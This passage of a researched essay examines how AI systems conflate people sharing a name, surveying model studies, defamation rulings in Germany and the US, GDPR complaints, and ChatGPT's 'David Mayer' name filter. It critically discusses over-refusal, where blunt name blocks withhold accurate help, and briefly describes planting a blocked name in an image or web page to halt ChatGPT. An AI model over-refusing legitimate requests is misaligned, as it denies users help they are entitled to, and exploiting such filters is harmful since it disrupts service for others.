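Newer language models use context much better. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave several models a text and up to sixteen possible matches from Wikipedia or Wikidata. Their two best combinations of search method and model scored 86.3 and 88.5 out of 100 on a set of tests that includes ShadowLink, compared with a previous best of 82.3. These scores cover the whole set, though, and the other tests do not focus on overshadowed names.

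Models need context to distinguish people with identical names. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical people from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with the same name. Given only the names, every model scored zero out of five on these pairs, as expected, since identical names contain no evidence that the people differ. When the models also received historical evidence, one of them, Sol, separated four pairs and declined to decide on the fifth.

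Popularity still influences recent models in other ways. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that 22 models tended to choose famous wrong answers over less famous right ones in multiple-choice tests. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the correct answer was Marie de' Medici. In questions designed to exploit the bias, the correlation between an option's popularity and the model's accuracy in choosing it was −0.89. The finding supports a general bias towards famous people, but it isn't direct evidence about namesakes because the options had different names.

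Fame does not always make answers more accurate, either. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models could recall about entities at three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the known facts about the least popular group and 47% about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, while Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10% of the facts at every level. Developers therefore can't assume that a remedy for popularity bias in one model will work in another.

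### Why a reporter can become the criminal

A model can merge people who don't share a name, as when it calls the court reporter Ilsabet Corrowby a poisoner. Her name appears with the crime in every article she wrote about the trial, and a model may learn that association without learning that she was only reporting on the crime.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this kind of learning with invented countries and cities. They further trained existing models on sentences such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", using ten wordings for each fact. They then compared the probability the models gave to "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that had learned the relation should give it a much lower probability after "not", but the two probabilities were almost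 the same.

The models still looked knowledgeable because they answered simple questions about the new facts with 100% accuracy, but they struggled when they had to use the facts in another way. For instance, Llama 3 8B had also learned which animal each city was famous for, but it was right only 39% of the time when asked which animal Andoria's capital was famous for. The much larger 70B version did no better, at 35%.

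The researchers also trained the models on text that expressed the same facts indirectly. A passage might give several cities different colours and then state that a country's capital was green. The country appeared equally often with every city, so the model could not rely on which names occurred together. After this training, accuracy on the question about the capital's animal rose to 93% for the 8B model and 91% for the 70B model. The models could learn the relation, but when trained on ordinary sentences they had taken the easier route of learning which names occurred together.

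A similar shortcut could explain role swaps. Articles about the trial use Corrowby's name alongside "poisoned", "guilty" and "business partner". If the model learned mainly that these words occur together, it could respond to a question about her by bringing up the crime and describing her as the poisoner. This explanation would also predict ChatGPT's error about Brian Hood, whose name appeared in coverage of other people's bribery.

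The evidence is indirect, however, because Zhang, Li and Wu studied capitals and animals, using models that learned from a small set of similar sentences. They suggest that models may learn common facts properly in pretraining because those facts appear in many different forms. If so, role swaps should be more likely for someone who appears only in near-identical reports of one case than for someone described in many varied articles. Hood's case can't settle the question, because the public record does not show what ChatGPT learned about him or how it produced the answer.

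## When is a statement that is true of someone else defamatory?

Bing and Google attributed other men's crimes to Jeffery Battle and Ashley MacIsaac. Newspapers had the same problem long before AI, because an accurate report about one person can lead readers to think badly of a namesake. So courts had to decide whether the namesake could sue over words that were true of someone else.

A claimant in a defamation case has to show that the statement was about them. This is one of five elements that Judge Adams (2026) lists for the US state of Delaware in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The other four are that the statement is defamatory in character, the defendant published it to a third party, the third party can understand why it is damaging, and the claimant suffered an injury. When two people share a name, the case can depend on which of them the statement refers to.

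### The two Harold Newsteads

The best-known English case about namesakes is *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940). The Daily Express had reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old man from Camberwell in London, went to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman of that name, but a hairdresser with the same name and about the same age, who also worked in Camberwell, sued the newspaper.

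The Court of Appeal held that the report could defame the hairdresser, even though it was true of the barman and the newspaper had not meant to refer to anyone else. The test was whether reasonable readers would take the words to be about the hairdresser. The court thought the publisher should bear the risk of the coincidence, since it had put the words into circulation and the namesake had done nothing. The jury set the hairdresser's damages at only one farthing, a quarter of a penny.

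An identifying detail protects a namesake only if it does not also fit that namesake. The report gave an age and a district, which usually help to identify someone, but both men matched them. Including the occupation would have told them apart.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Edrik Vansholme and it answers only, "Edrik Vansholme served four years in prison for arson." This is true of the man from Marrowgate. But a user who knows only the caretaker would probably think it meant him, and the caretaker could have a claim under the reasoning in *Newstead*. Lee and colleagues would call this an "ambiguous answer", which they judge more leniently than an answer that merges two people. A court might be less lenient if the missing detail makes readers think of the wrong man.

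The caretaker would have an easier case against a merged answer that mentions his job and town, because it clearly refers to him and the part about prison is false. Bing's summary likewise made clear which Battle it meant by introducing him as The Aerospace Professor. The user's question can also identify the subject. Someone who asks about "the caretaker Edrik Vansholme" will read even the one-sentence answer as a statement about the caretaker.

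### Why fault matters in the United States

The Daily Express could be liable without having been careless, but US law requires some fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Private people usually have less to prove. Adams explains that in Tennessee, a publisher's negligence in failing to find out the truth can be enough. In the US, Harold Newstead might therefore have had to show that a careful newspaper would have printed the barman's occupation.

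Fault is harder to establish when a machine wrote the words. Reporters and editors read a story before it appears, but nobody at Google or Microsoft reads an AI summary before the user does. To prove actual malice, a claimant must show what the responsible people at the company knew or suspected, and those people have probably never heard of the claimant until someone complains. US cases about AI have therefore focused on what warnings the company gave and whether anyone had told it about the error.

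A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding the company at fault. The main question in the German cases has been whether an AI summary is the company's own statement.

### What Google's overview claimed about two publishers

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Another search six days later produced similar text.

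According to one or both overviews, the business lured customers into "subscription traps", kept demanding money from people who had already paid, and failed to unlock digital content they had bought. It supposedly ignored written enquiries and often changed its name and web address to make itself harder to trace. According to one overview, it also billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. Both ended with advice on what readers could do.

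The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an injunction, arguing that the overviews had mixed in information about unrelated firms. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich largely agreed (LG München I, 2026). The overviews listed the other firms in brackets, as if they and the publisher belonged together. They also cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher, and the court found that the accusation about phone calls was clearly based on that warning.

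The published judgment omits most of the other firms' names. The one that remains, SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, does not resemble the publisher's name, but the omitted ones might. It is therefore unclear whether similar names caused the confusion or the system linked the businesses for another reason, such as similar customer complaints.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

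German law distinguishes people who directly interfere with someone's rights from those who only contribute to the interference. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that a search engine that shows links to other people's pages is an "indirect interferer", liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated Google as a direct interferer, so the overview counted as Google's own statement.

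The overview presented the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and its opening "Yes" confirmed the user's suspicion. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it. The court gave most weight to the fact that the overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publisher with the other firms or accused it of switching between names.

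This reasoning applies well to conflation. When a summary merges two people, every source can be accurate and the false statement may appear only in the summary. The court pointed out that the victim could not sue the owners of the source pages in that case, because they had never made the accusation. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a person would have no adequate remedy for a harmful claim that took some checking to disprove.

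Google relied on a 2018 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make search engines check every page they list. That court reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that search companies have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI overviews. They reasoned that people can find what they need from links alone, and that Google could check an overview by comparing its text with the pages behind it, without contacting anyone who wrote them.

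Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this does not normally excuse whoever made the statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so a self-contained claim there can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

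The court also noted that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable, so it did not decide whether a prominent warning in the text itself would have made a difference. A sentence saying that these complaints concerned another company would have changed the overview's meaning and might have prevented the defamation, whereas a general reminder that AI makes mistakes would not have told readers this.

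Google's system later produced a sentence much like that. LG München I noted in paragraph 5 of its judgment that newer overviews for such searches included an express warning not to confuse the publisher with a "dubious" firm mentioned in similar contexts. By then, at least, the system could distinguish the businesses. Google said that a machine-learning revision had removed the original text.

The court granted the injunction despite the new wording because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. This standard is hard to meet for a system that generates a new answer each time, since one correct overview does not guarantee another.

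### How much the complaint mattered in Munich

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still returned a text with similar main points. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

The judges considered whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide, because Google had received one and still had not compared the overview with its sources. They rejected Google's argument that it only had to act on obvious violations.

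The injunction covers most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers lost on two accusations. One was that they worked with a debt collection agency. They had not disproved this, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other did not appear in either overview, although readers might have inferred it.

Both claimants were companies, so they relied on a right that protects a business's reputation rather than the one that protects individuals. It was also easier than in *Newstead* to decide whom the text referred to, because the court did not have to choose between two businesses with the same name. Google objected that the overview did not name the parent company and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. The court replied that the first overview named both, so readers could recognise them.

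The ruling is preliminary. A Google spokesperson called it "not yet final" and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that the company would appeal.

### A different view in Berlin

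Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view of AI summaries. A perfume company had sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition, complaining that Google's AI features listed cheap imitations of its fragrances when users asked for "scent twins". The court rejected both claims.

A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The court held that Google met neither condition. It reasoned that an attentive user recognises an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. The summary's content depends on what others have published. Google therefore did not need to add a disclaimer distancing itself from the text. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors,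 and Google had no stake in the imitations' sales.

The two courts disagree about how ordinary users understand an AI summary, but the Berlin case concerned what counts as using a trademark, not anyone's reputation. It also involved no mix-up, since the websites behind the summaries did compare the imitations with the originals. The perfume company expressly declined to argue that Google had failed to act after a complaint. Another court could accept both results by treating a summary as Google's own statement when the summary combines facts that no source combines.

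Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, treats them as competing views of what a search engine does. It finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works, because systems generate summaries on request from information on other people's websites. That description is accurate, but it does not explain who should be responsible for a claim that appears on none of those websites.

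### A professor's conviction attributed to a doctor

A third German court, in Aachen, has since followed the Munich court in a case about an individual. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, identifies the decision as an order of September 24, 2026 (8 O 268/26).

The claimant, a doctor, was a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June. On August 28, a colleague told him what a search for his name and *Freistellung* (release from work duties) had returned. Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes full answers, attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to him. All of these involved a different former professor. Pfitzer calls it a mix-up of two professors but does not say whether they had the same name.

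The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the error. Google answered that it would take no action, and it did not change its position after a lawyer's warning letter on September 15. Searches with other terms produced similar texts. The court prohibited three versions of the answer less than four weeks after the colleague's tip. Battle, who sued in 2023, still has no public ruling on his libel claim.

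The doctor supported his case with a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal proceedings had been against someone else. They held that Google was responsible for the answers because it provided the AI search, and that it could easily have checked them. They wrote that Google would have found that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

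That last suggestion is optimistic, because chatbots often back down when challenged, so an AI's agreement that it was wrong is weak evidence. Comparing the statement with sources, as the Munich court proposed, would be a better test. The Aachen court relied partly on Google's knowledge of the error, so its order does not show that a company would be liable before anyone had complained.

A court must also find that the summary is false. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that an incorrect AI overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false.

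### When a warning protected the developer

In May 2025, a court in Georgia granted summary judgment to OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. Mark Walters, a US radio host, had sued over ChatGPT output that contained a made-up claim that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The journalist who received the output did not believe it.

One question was whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have taken the output as fact. The court concluded that the evidence did not support this. According to Adams, that evidence included OpenAI's warnings and how it had shown them.

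Walters also had to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. Knowing that the system sometimes makes mistakes was not enough to establish actual malice.

The decision in *Walters* depended heavily on who had read the output. A landlord who searches for an applicant's name may have no reason to doubt the answer or investigate it. The case therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a warning will protect a developer against a claim by someone like the caretaker.

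### When someone had already complained

Robby Starbuck, a US filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products. Some accused him of sexual assault, of having a criminal record or of involvement in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck alleges that the systems invented both the accusations and the sources they cited, and Google does not contend that the statements are true. The case is therefore about hallucination rather than conflation, but the court's treatment of warnings and complaints could matter to people confused with a namesake.

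On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Google had argued that its warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the outputs. Adams postponed that question because the court did not know what the warnings contained, how prominent they were, or whether they had appeared to people researching Starbuck. Google also could not rely on *Walters*, since the court there had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. In Delaware, a claimant also does not have to prove that a reader believed the statement.

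In December 2023 Starbuck posted on X to complain about false claims by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and then exchanged emails with a Google employee. In July and August 2025 he sent two written notices that reached Google's legal department. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after those notices.

Adams held that the notices might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have corrected them. If Starbuck can prove this and show that those people did nothing, he could have evidence of actual malice. He would still have to show what the individuals responsible knew, because US law does not attribute actual malice to a company as a whole. In *Walters*, by contrast, the court saw no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to suspect the output.

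This early ruling applied a low standard. Adams asked only whether Starbuck's claims were possible, and had not seen the notices. For now, the court also accepted an allegation, based on the AI's own output, that the AI had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that this number came from the same systems Starbuck calls unreliable, which is a reasonable objection once there is evidence to examine. Google also agreed to assume, only for this motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the court did not have to decide that question.

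### Should a complaint be enough to make a company liable?

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who compared Bing's summary of Battle with a list of links, argues for liability after notice in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023). He proposes that a company should have to act once somebody tells it that its model is making a specific false accusation. The company then knows the claim is false, so even a public figure could show actual malice if the company takes no reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it.

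Volokh calls this "notice-and-blocking". A website can take down a page, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time, so the company has to prevent the model from producing the claim again. He would also let private people bring some negligence claims over how a company designed its system.

A complaint is especially useful when two people have been conflated, because the person complaining can usually supply the missing identifying detail. Battle could have told Microsoft that he spelled his first name differently and had never been to prison. Microsoft could then have checked the two sources behind the summary and seen that they described different men, without investigating every Battle in its search index.

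The main objection is that companies would become too cautious. Grünecker warns that treating every generated response as the provider's own could lead to "overly restrictive content moderation". The warning is about broad liability of the Munich kind, but it also applies to complaints. A company that receives a complaint can investigate it or stop answering questions about the name. Refusing to answer is cheaper and may be safer in court, but it withholds accurate information about everyone else who shares the name. Someone who really was convicted of a crime could exploit this by falsely claiming mistaken identity.

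Courts can reduce the last risk by asking for evidence, such as the Aachen doctor's sworn statement. The wider fear is harder to assess. Google asserted at the Munich hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the judges noted that it had not substantiated the claim.

The objection seems weakest when a system has merged people from search results, because the company need only check whether the page about the crime describes the person in the rest of the answer. This is harder when the model answered from training alone, because there may be no page to compare. In that case, the company might reasonably leave out an accusation it cannot trace to any source.

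Liability after notice has another weakness, since it helps only people who learn what a model has told others about them.

### What developers would have reason to do

If courts applied the reasoning in *Newstead*, developers would want each damaging statement to include a detail that rules out namesakes. A model could answer that the Edrik Vansholme who went to prison for arson lived in Marrowgate, and that it has no information linking him to the school caretaker of the same name in Lower Quenby. Adding his age would not help if it also fit the caretaker.

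The Munich judgment gives developers a reason to check every damaging claim against its source before showing the answer. Searching the law firm's warning for the publisher's name would have exposed that error. For people with identical names, the system would also have to compare details such as jobs and towns. Developers would have good reason to make the model state clearly when a page concerns someone else, rather than rely on general disclaimers.

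Under the Berlin approach, the safest summary would stay close to its sources and link to them. This would discourage a model from combining pages in new ways, which is how Bing appears to have merged the two Battles. It would not help if the search retrieved only the arsonist's page for a question about the caretaker, because every sentence could match that page and still mislead the user.

*Walters* gives developers a reason to display clear warnings, but less reason to look for errors about particular people. Looking may even increase a company's legal risk, because it could be held to have known about any error it finds and fails to fix. If Starbuck's argument succeeds, developers would also need a complaints process that reaches someone who can correct the system, and the correction would have to work when users rephrase the question. In the Aachen case, new search terms brought up similar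 claims even after the doctor had complained.

Under any of these rules, a model that refuses to discuss a person's criminal record is unlikely to defame anyone. The courts heard from people harmed by false answers, but not from users who needed correct ones, such as a landlord in Marrowgate with a legitimate reason to ask about the arsonist.

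## What do data protection rules require, and does blocking a name help?

People in the European Union who find a false claim about themselves in a chatbot's answer can also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, entitles them to demand a correction from the company and to complain to a public authority free of charge. They don't have to show that the claim damaged their reputation or that anyone believed it. But so far the authorities have been much slower than the German courts. One remedy OpenAI has used, a filter that stops ChatGPT from writing a name, also affects everyone else with that name.

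### Why the rules assume one record per person

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep this data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate data about them. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some circumstances, such as when a company has used the data unlawfully. There are exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression.

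These rules are easy to apply to a bank's customer database. If both Edrik Vansholmes use the same bank, each has a separate account number, and a clerk can correct the caretaker's address without changing the arsonist's.

A language model has no such records. OpenAI made this point at a hearing in April 2024, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The sentence "Edrik Vansholme served four years for arson" may therefore not exist anywhere until the model writes it.

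Applying any of the three rules then depends on working out who is meant. The sentence about arson is accurate for only one of the two men. Training the model to say "caretaker" instead of "arsonist" after the name would correct answers about the caretaker but introduce errors into answers about the arsonist. Erasing everything the model associates with the name would remove information about both men.

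OpenAI told the Italian authority that it responds to correction requests by training the model further to fix the specific error where possible, and otherwise by filtering the information out of ChatGPT's answers. It also said that its models refuse to give out private or sensitive information unless the person is a public figure. A model can't apply that exception reliably if a private person shares a name with a public one.

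### The wrong birth date

In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy non-profit noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a "public figure". The group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to the complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the false date, and OpenAI told him this was impossible. The group also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data led to the error or where that data came from.

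ChatGPT had no namesake to confuse Schrems with, but it still got his birthday wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did when Kalai asked for his own. OpenAI apparently could not make a correction as narrow as changing one date for one well-known person.

The reason is unclear, since OpenAI had told the Italian authority a few months earlier that it could keep someone's personal information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether, which would have stopped the false date. OpenAI probably could not block the date without blocking much more. A group of European regulators later noticed the same pattern. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the group's finding that OpenAI suggests people move "from rectification to erasure" when a correction is too difficult technically. Someone who wants ChatGPT to give their correct birthday may therefore only be able to stop it from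 giving one.

The complaint has moved slowly. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first tried conciliation. In June 2024 OpenAI replied to Schrems's request for his data, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The Austrian authority decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb still listed it as pending 19 months after filing.

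### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer, reproduced in the complaint that noyb (2025) later filed for him, described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also described him as serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

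Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the complaint calls the age gap in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. These details made the story more dangerous because a neighbour who read it would have recognised him.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI and, according to noyb, received only a "template-answer". On March 20, 2025, noyb complained on his behalf to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. It argued that the answer was personal data about Holmen, that it was false, and that OpenAI had breached Article 5(1)(d) by not taking every reasonable step to prevent that. noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for limits on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

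How ChatGPT arrived at the story is still unknown. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* describes failed attempts to reproduce it with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. noyb said the answer could be reproduced from other accounts but did not share evidence. The failures don't show that the original answer was faked, because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in the meantime and the other four chatbots are different systems.

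In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledges that Holmen's earlier searches that day could have influenced the answer about his children. It says he had also entered his brother's name and got "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". noyb told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off, but a chatbot can still draw on earlier messages in the same chat, and noyb has released only a screenshot of the answer. So it is hard to tell whether the correct details came from the model's training, from something Holmen had typed, or partly from luck. Trondheim, for instance, is one of Norway's largest cities and a reasonable guess for a Norwegian.

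Nobody has shown that ChatGPT confused Holmen with a real murderer. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected to his name. The search doesn't rule out that the story was based on a crime by someone with a different name, but on present evidence it looks more like the invented lawsuit against the baker Tamsel Okerwright than the merging of the two Vansholmes. The Decoder contrasts it with an error that had a traceable source, in which Microsoft's Copilot described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on.

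Article 5 covers inaccurate data whether a model invented it or took it from someone else's life, so the origin of the error makes little difference to noyb's legal argument. The origin does affect the remedy, because an identifying detail would not have helped Holmen and would not help Okerwright either.

After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer, according to an AFP report in Dawn (2025). noyb says the false information remains in the system. The saved conversation still contained it when noyb complained. It is harder to establish whether the model itself still contains it, and that may not be a clear question if the model made up the story while answering.

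### Whether a warning is enough

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI relied on such notices in its defence to the Italian authority, arguing that nobody should treat ChatGPT as an accurate source and that no one can make a language model accurate all the time.

The GDPR's wording partly supports this argument. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to fix data that is inaccurate given what they use it for. If the purpose is to train a program to write fluent text, a wrong birthday may not matter much.

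The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023 that considered this point. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI's purpose is to train the model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it added that the model's answers, including those about individuals, are "likely to be taken as factually accurate by end users", a passage quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

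The taskforce therefore wanted OpenAI to explain that its text may be biased or made up. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* (2024) reports that the taskforce called such explanations "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A warning helps users avoid misreading an answer, but the company must still work to make the answer accurate.

The taskforce's views were preliminary, and it did not decide anyone's complaint or specify which steps are reasonable. The law does not require perfection, so OpenAI's argument that errors are unavoidable is somewhat persuasive for an error that nobody has reported, but much less so once someone like Holmen has reported it.

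### What happened to the Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers on March 30, 2023, when it temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. In April, it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met several conditions. One was that OpenAI offer an online tool that let anyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to make corrections and that people could meanwhile contact it by email or through a form.

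On November 2, 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had failed to report a data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT, had told people too little about how it used their data, had no age checks, and had not run a public information campaign as ordered.

The fine did not cover inaccurate answers. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, treated them as a breach that was still going on in February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised base in the EU. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its EU base leads cross-border cases. The Garante therefore sent the accuracy question to Ireland and kept only the breaches it regarded as complete before that date.

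A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. It held that the Italian authority should have handed over the whole case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The authority had lawfully opened its investigation in January 2024, but OpenAI's Irish base gained recognition before the authority reached its final decision. The court rejected the distinction between completed and continuing breaches, partly because an authority would have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether it could hear the case at all. The court did not consider OpenAI's other objections, and it did not decide whether the company had committed any of the alleged breaches. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

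Holmen's complaint, filed in Norway, has also gone to Ireland. noyb had tried to avoid this by directing the complaint at OpenAI's US company, arguing that the Dublin office, where it could find only 22 employees on LinkedIn, had no real power over the model. According to the log on noyb's website, the Irish authority has been the lead since June 2025 and the complaint was still pending 20 months after filing, whereas the doctor in Aachen had his court order within weeks.

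### When ChatGPT stopped at "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then erased the text and showed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media found that using the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, caused the error and ended the chat.

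Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza as other names that had the same effect. It attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule outside the model that stops the output before it reaches the user. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products.

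OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, a problem the company fixed in early December. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the remaining names still stopped the chatbot, and OpenAI would not comment on individual cases.

According to Ars Technica, OpenAI had probably blocked the other names after complaints about false statements. The best evidence is the case of Brian Hood, the mayor whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as an offender in a bribery case. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled that dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica's reporters found that ChatGPT could not continue a response past his name. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment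 scandal that ChatGPT made up about him, though he said that OpenAI never contacted him.

The explanation fits the other names less well. Zittrain, also a law professor, said he had made no removal request, according to IFLScience. Guido Scorza is the name of a board member of the Italian data protection authority, but OpenAI has not said why the name was on the list. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI, yet his name worked normally.

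Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the filter was for, if it was for anyone in particular. Some users suggested, without evidence, that it was for David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. IFLScience mentions a British theatre historian of the same name, who had died the year before at 94 and had once been mistaken for a terrorist.

### What a name filter blocks and what it misses

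A name filter is quick to set up and stops every false claim that includes the name, however the model words it. It also works against role swaps like Hood's, where an identifying detail is little help.

But the filter matches a string of letters, so it blocks the name no matter whom it refers to. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or thousands of people are named David Mayer. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Blocking a very rare name would still inconvenience the person who has it, because ChatGPT could no longer help them edit a CV with their name at the top.

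Blocking a name also lets strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint letters on a picture of a maths equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from using the page.

A filter on one spelling can let the false claim through under another. IFLScience reports that variations such as "David de Rothschild" did not trigger the error. No one seems to have tested misspellings systematically, but an exact-match filter would miss any that the developer hadn't added. A misspelled question might still trigger the filter, though, if ChatGPT corrected the name in its reply. 404 Media saw something similar when it asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards and got the same error.

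Blocking a name could fail badly for people who share it, as the false summary of Jeffery Battle shows. A filter on "Jeffery Battle" would have missed the version of the summary that spelled his first name "Jeffrey", and adding that spelling would have blocked accurate answers about the other man.

A filter may not satisfy the GDPR either. noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli told The Decoder that companies cannot just "hide" false information from users while continuing to process it internally. That argument is stronger for a false fact stored in a database than for a story a model generates. A more practical objection is that OpenAI's filter did not cover the API, so a tenant-screening service built on the API could still have received the false claim.

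### Narrower remedies

A company can block a particular claim about a particular person instead of a name. For the caretaker, the rule might be that ChatGPT must not state or imply that Edrik Vansholme of Lower Quenby committed arson. A second program would check each draft answer against the rule before the user saw it. It would have to recognise paraphrases of the claim, such as "he burned down a warehouse", and decide which Vansholme the draft describes. If the draft doesn't make that clear, the system could add the arsonist's town or leave the claim out.

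Blocking specific false claims about a person is essentially Volokh's notice-and-blocking. The Munich injunction against Google also prohibits specific accusations and leaves Google free to mention the publisher. This approach takes more work than matching a string, and it will sometimes miss a claim that is worded differently. OpenAI's agreement with Hood suggests that it is tempting to block the name instead. According to Ars Technica, the company agreed to filter out false statements about him, but its chatbot ended up unable to mention him.

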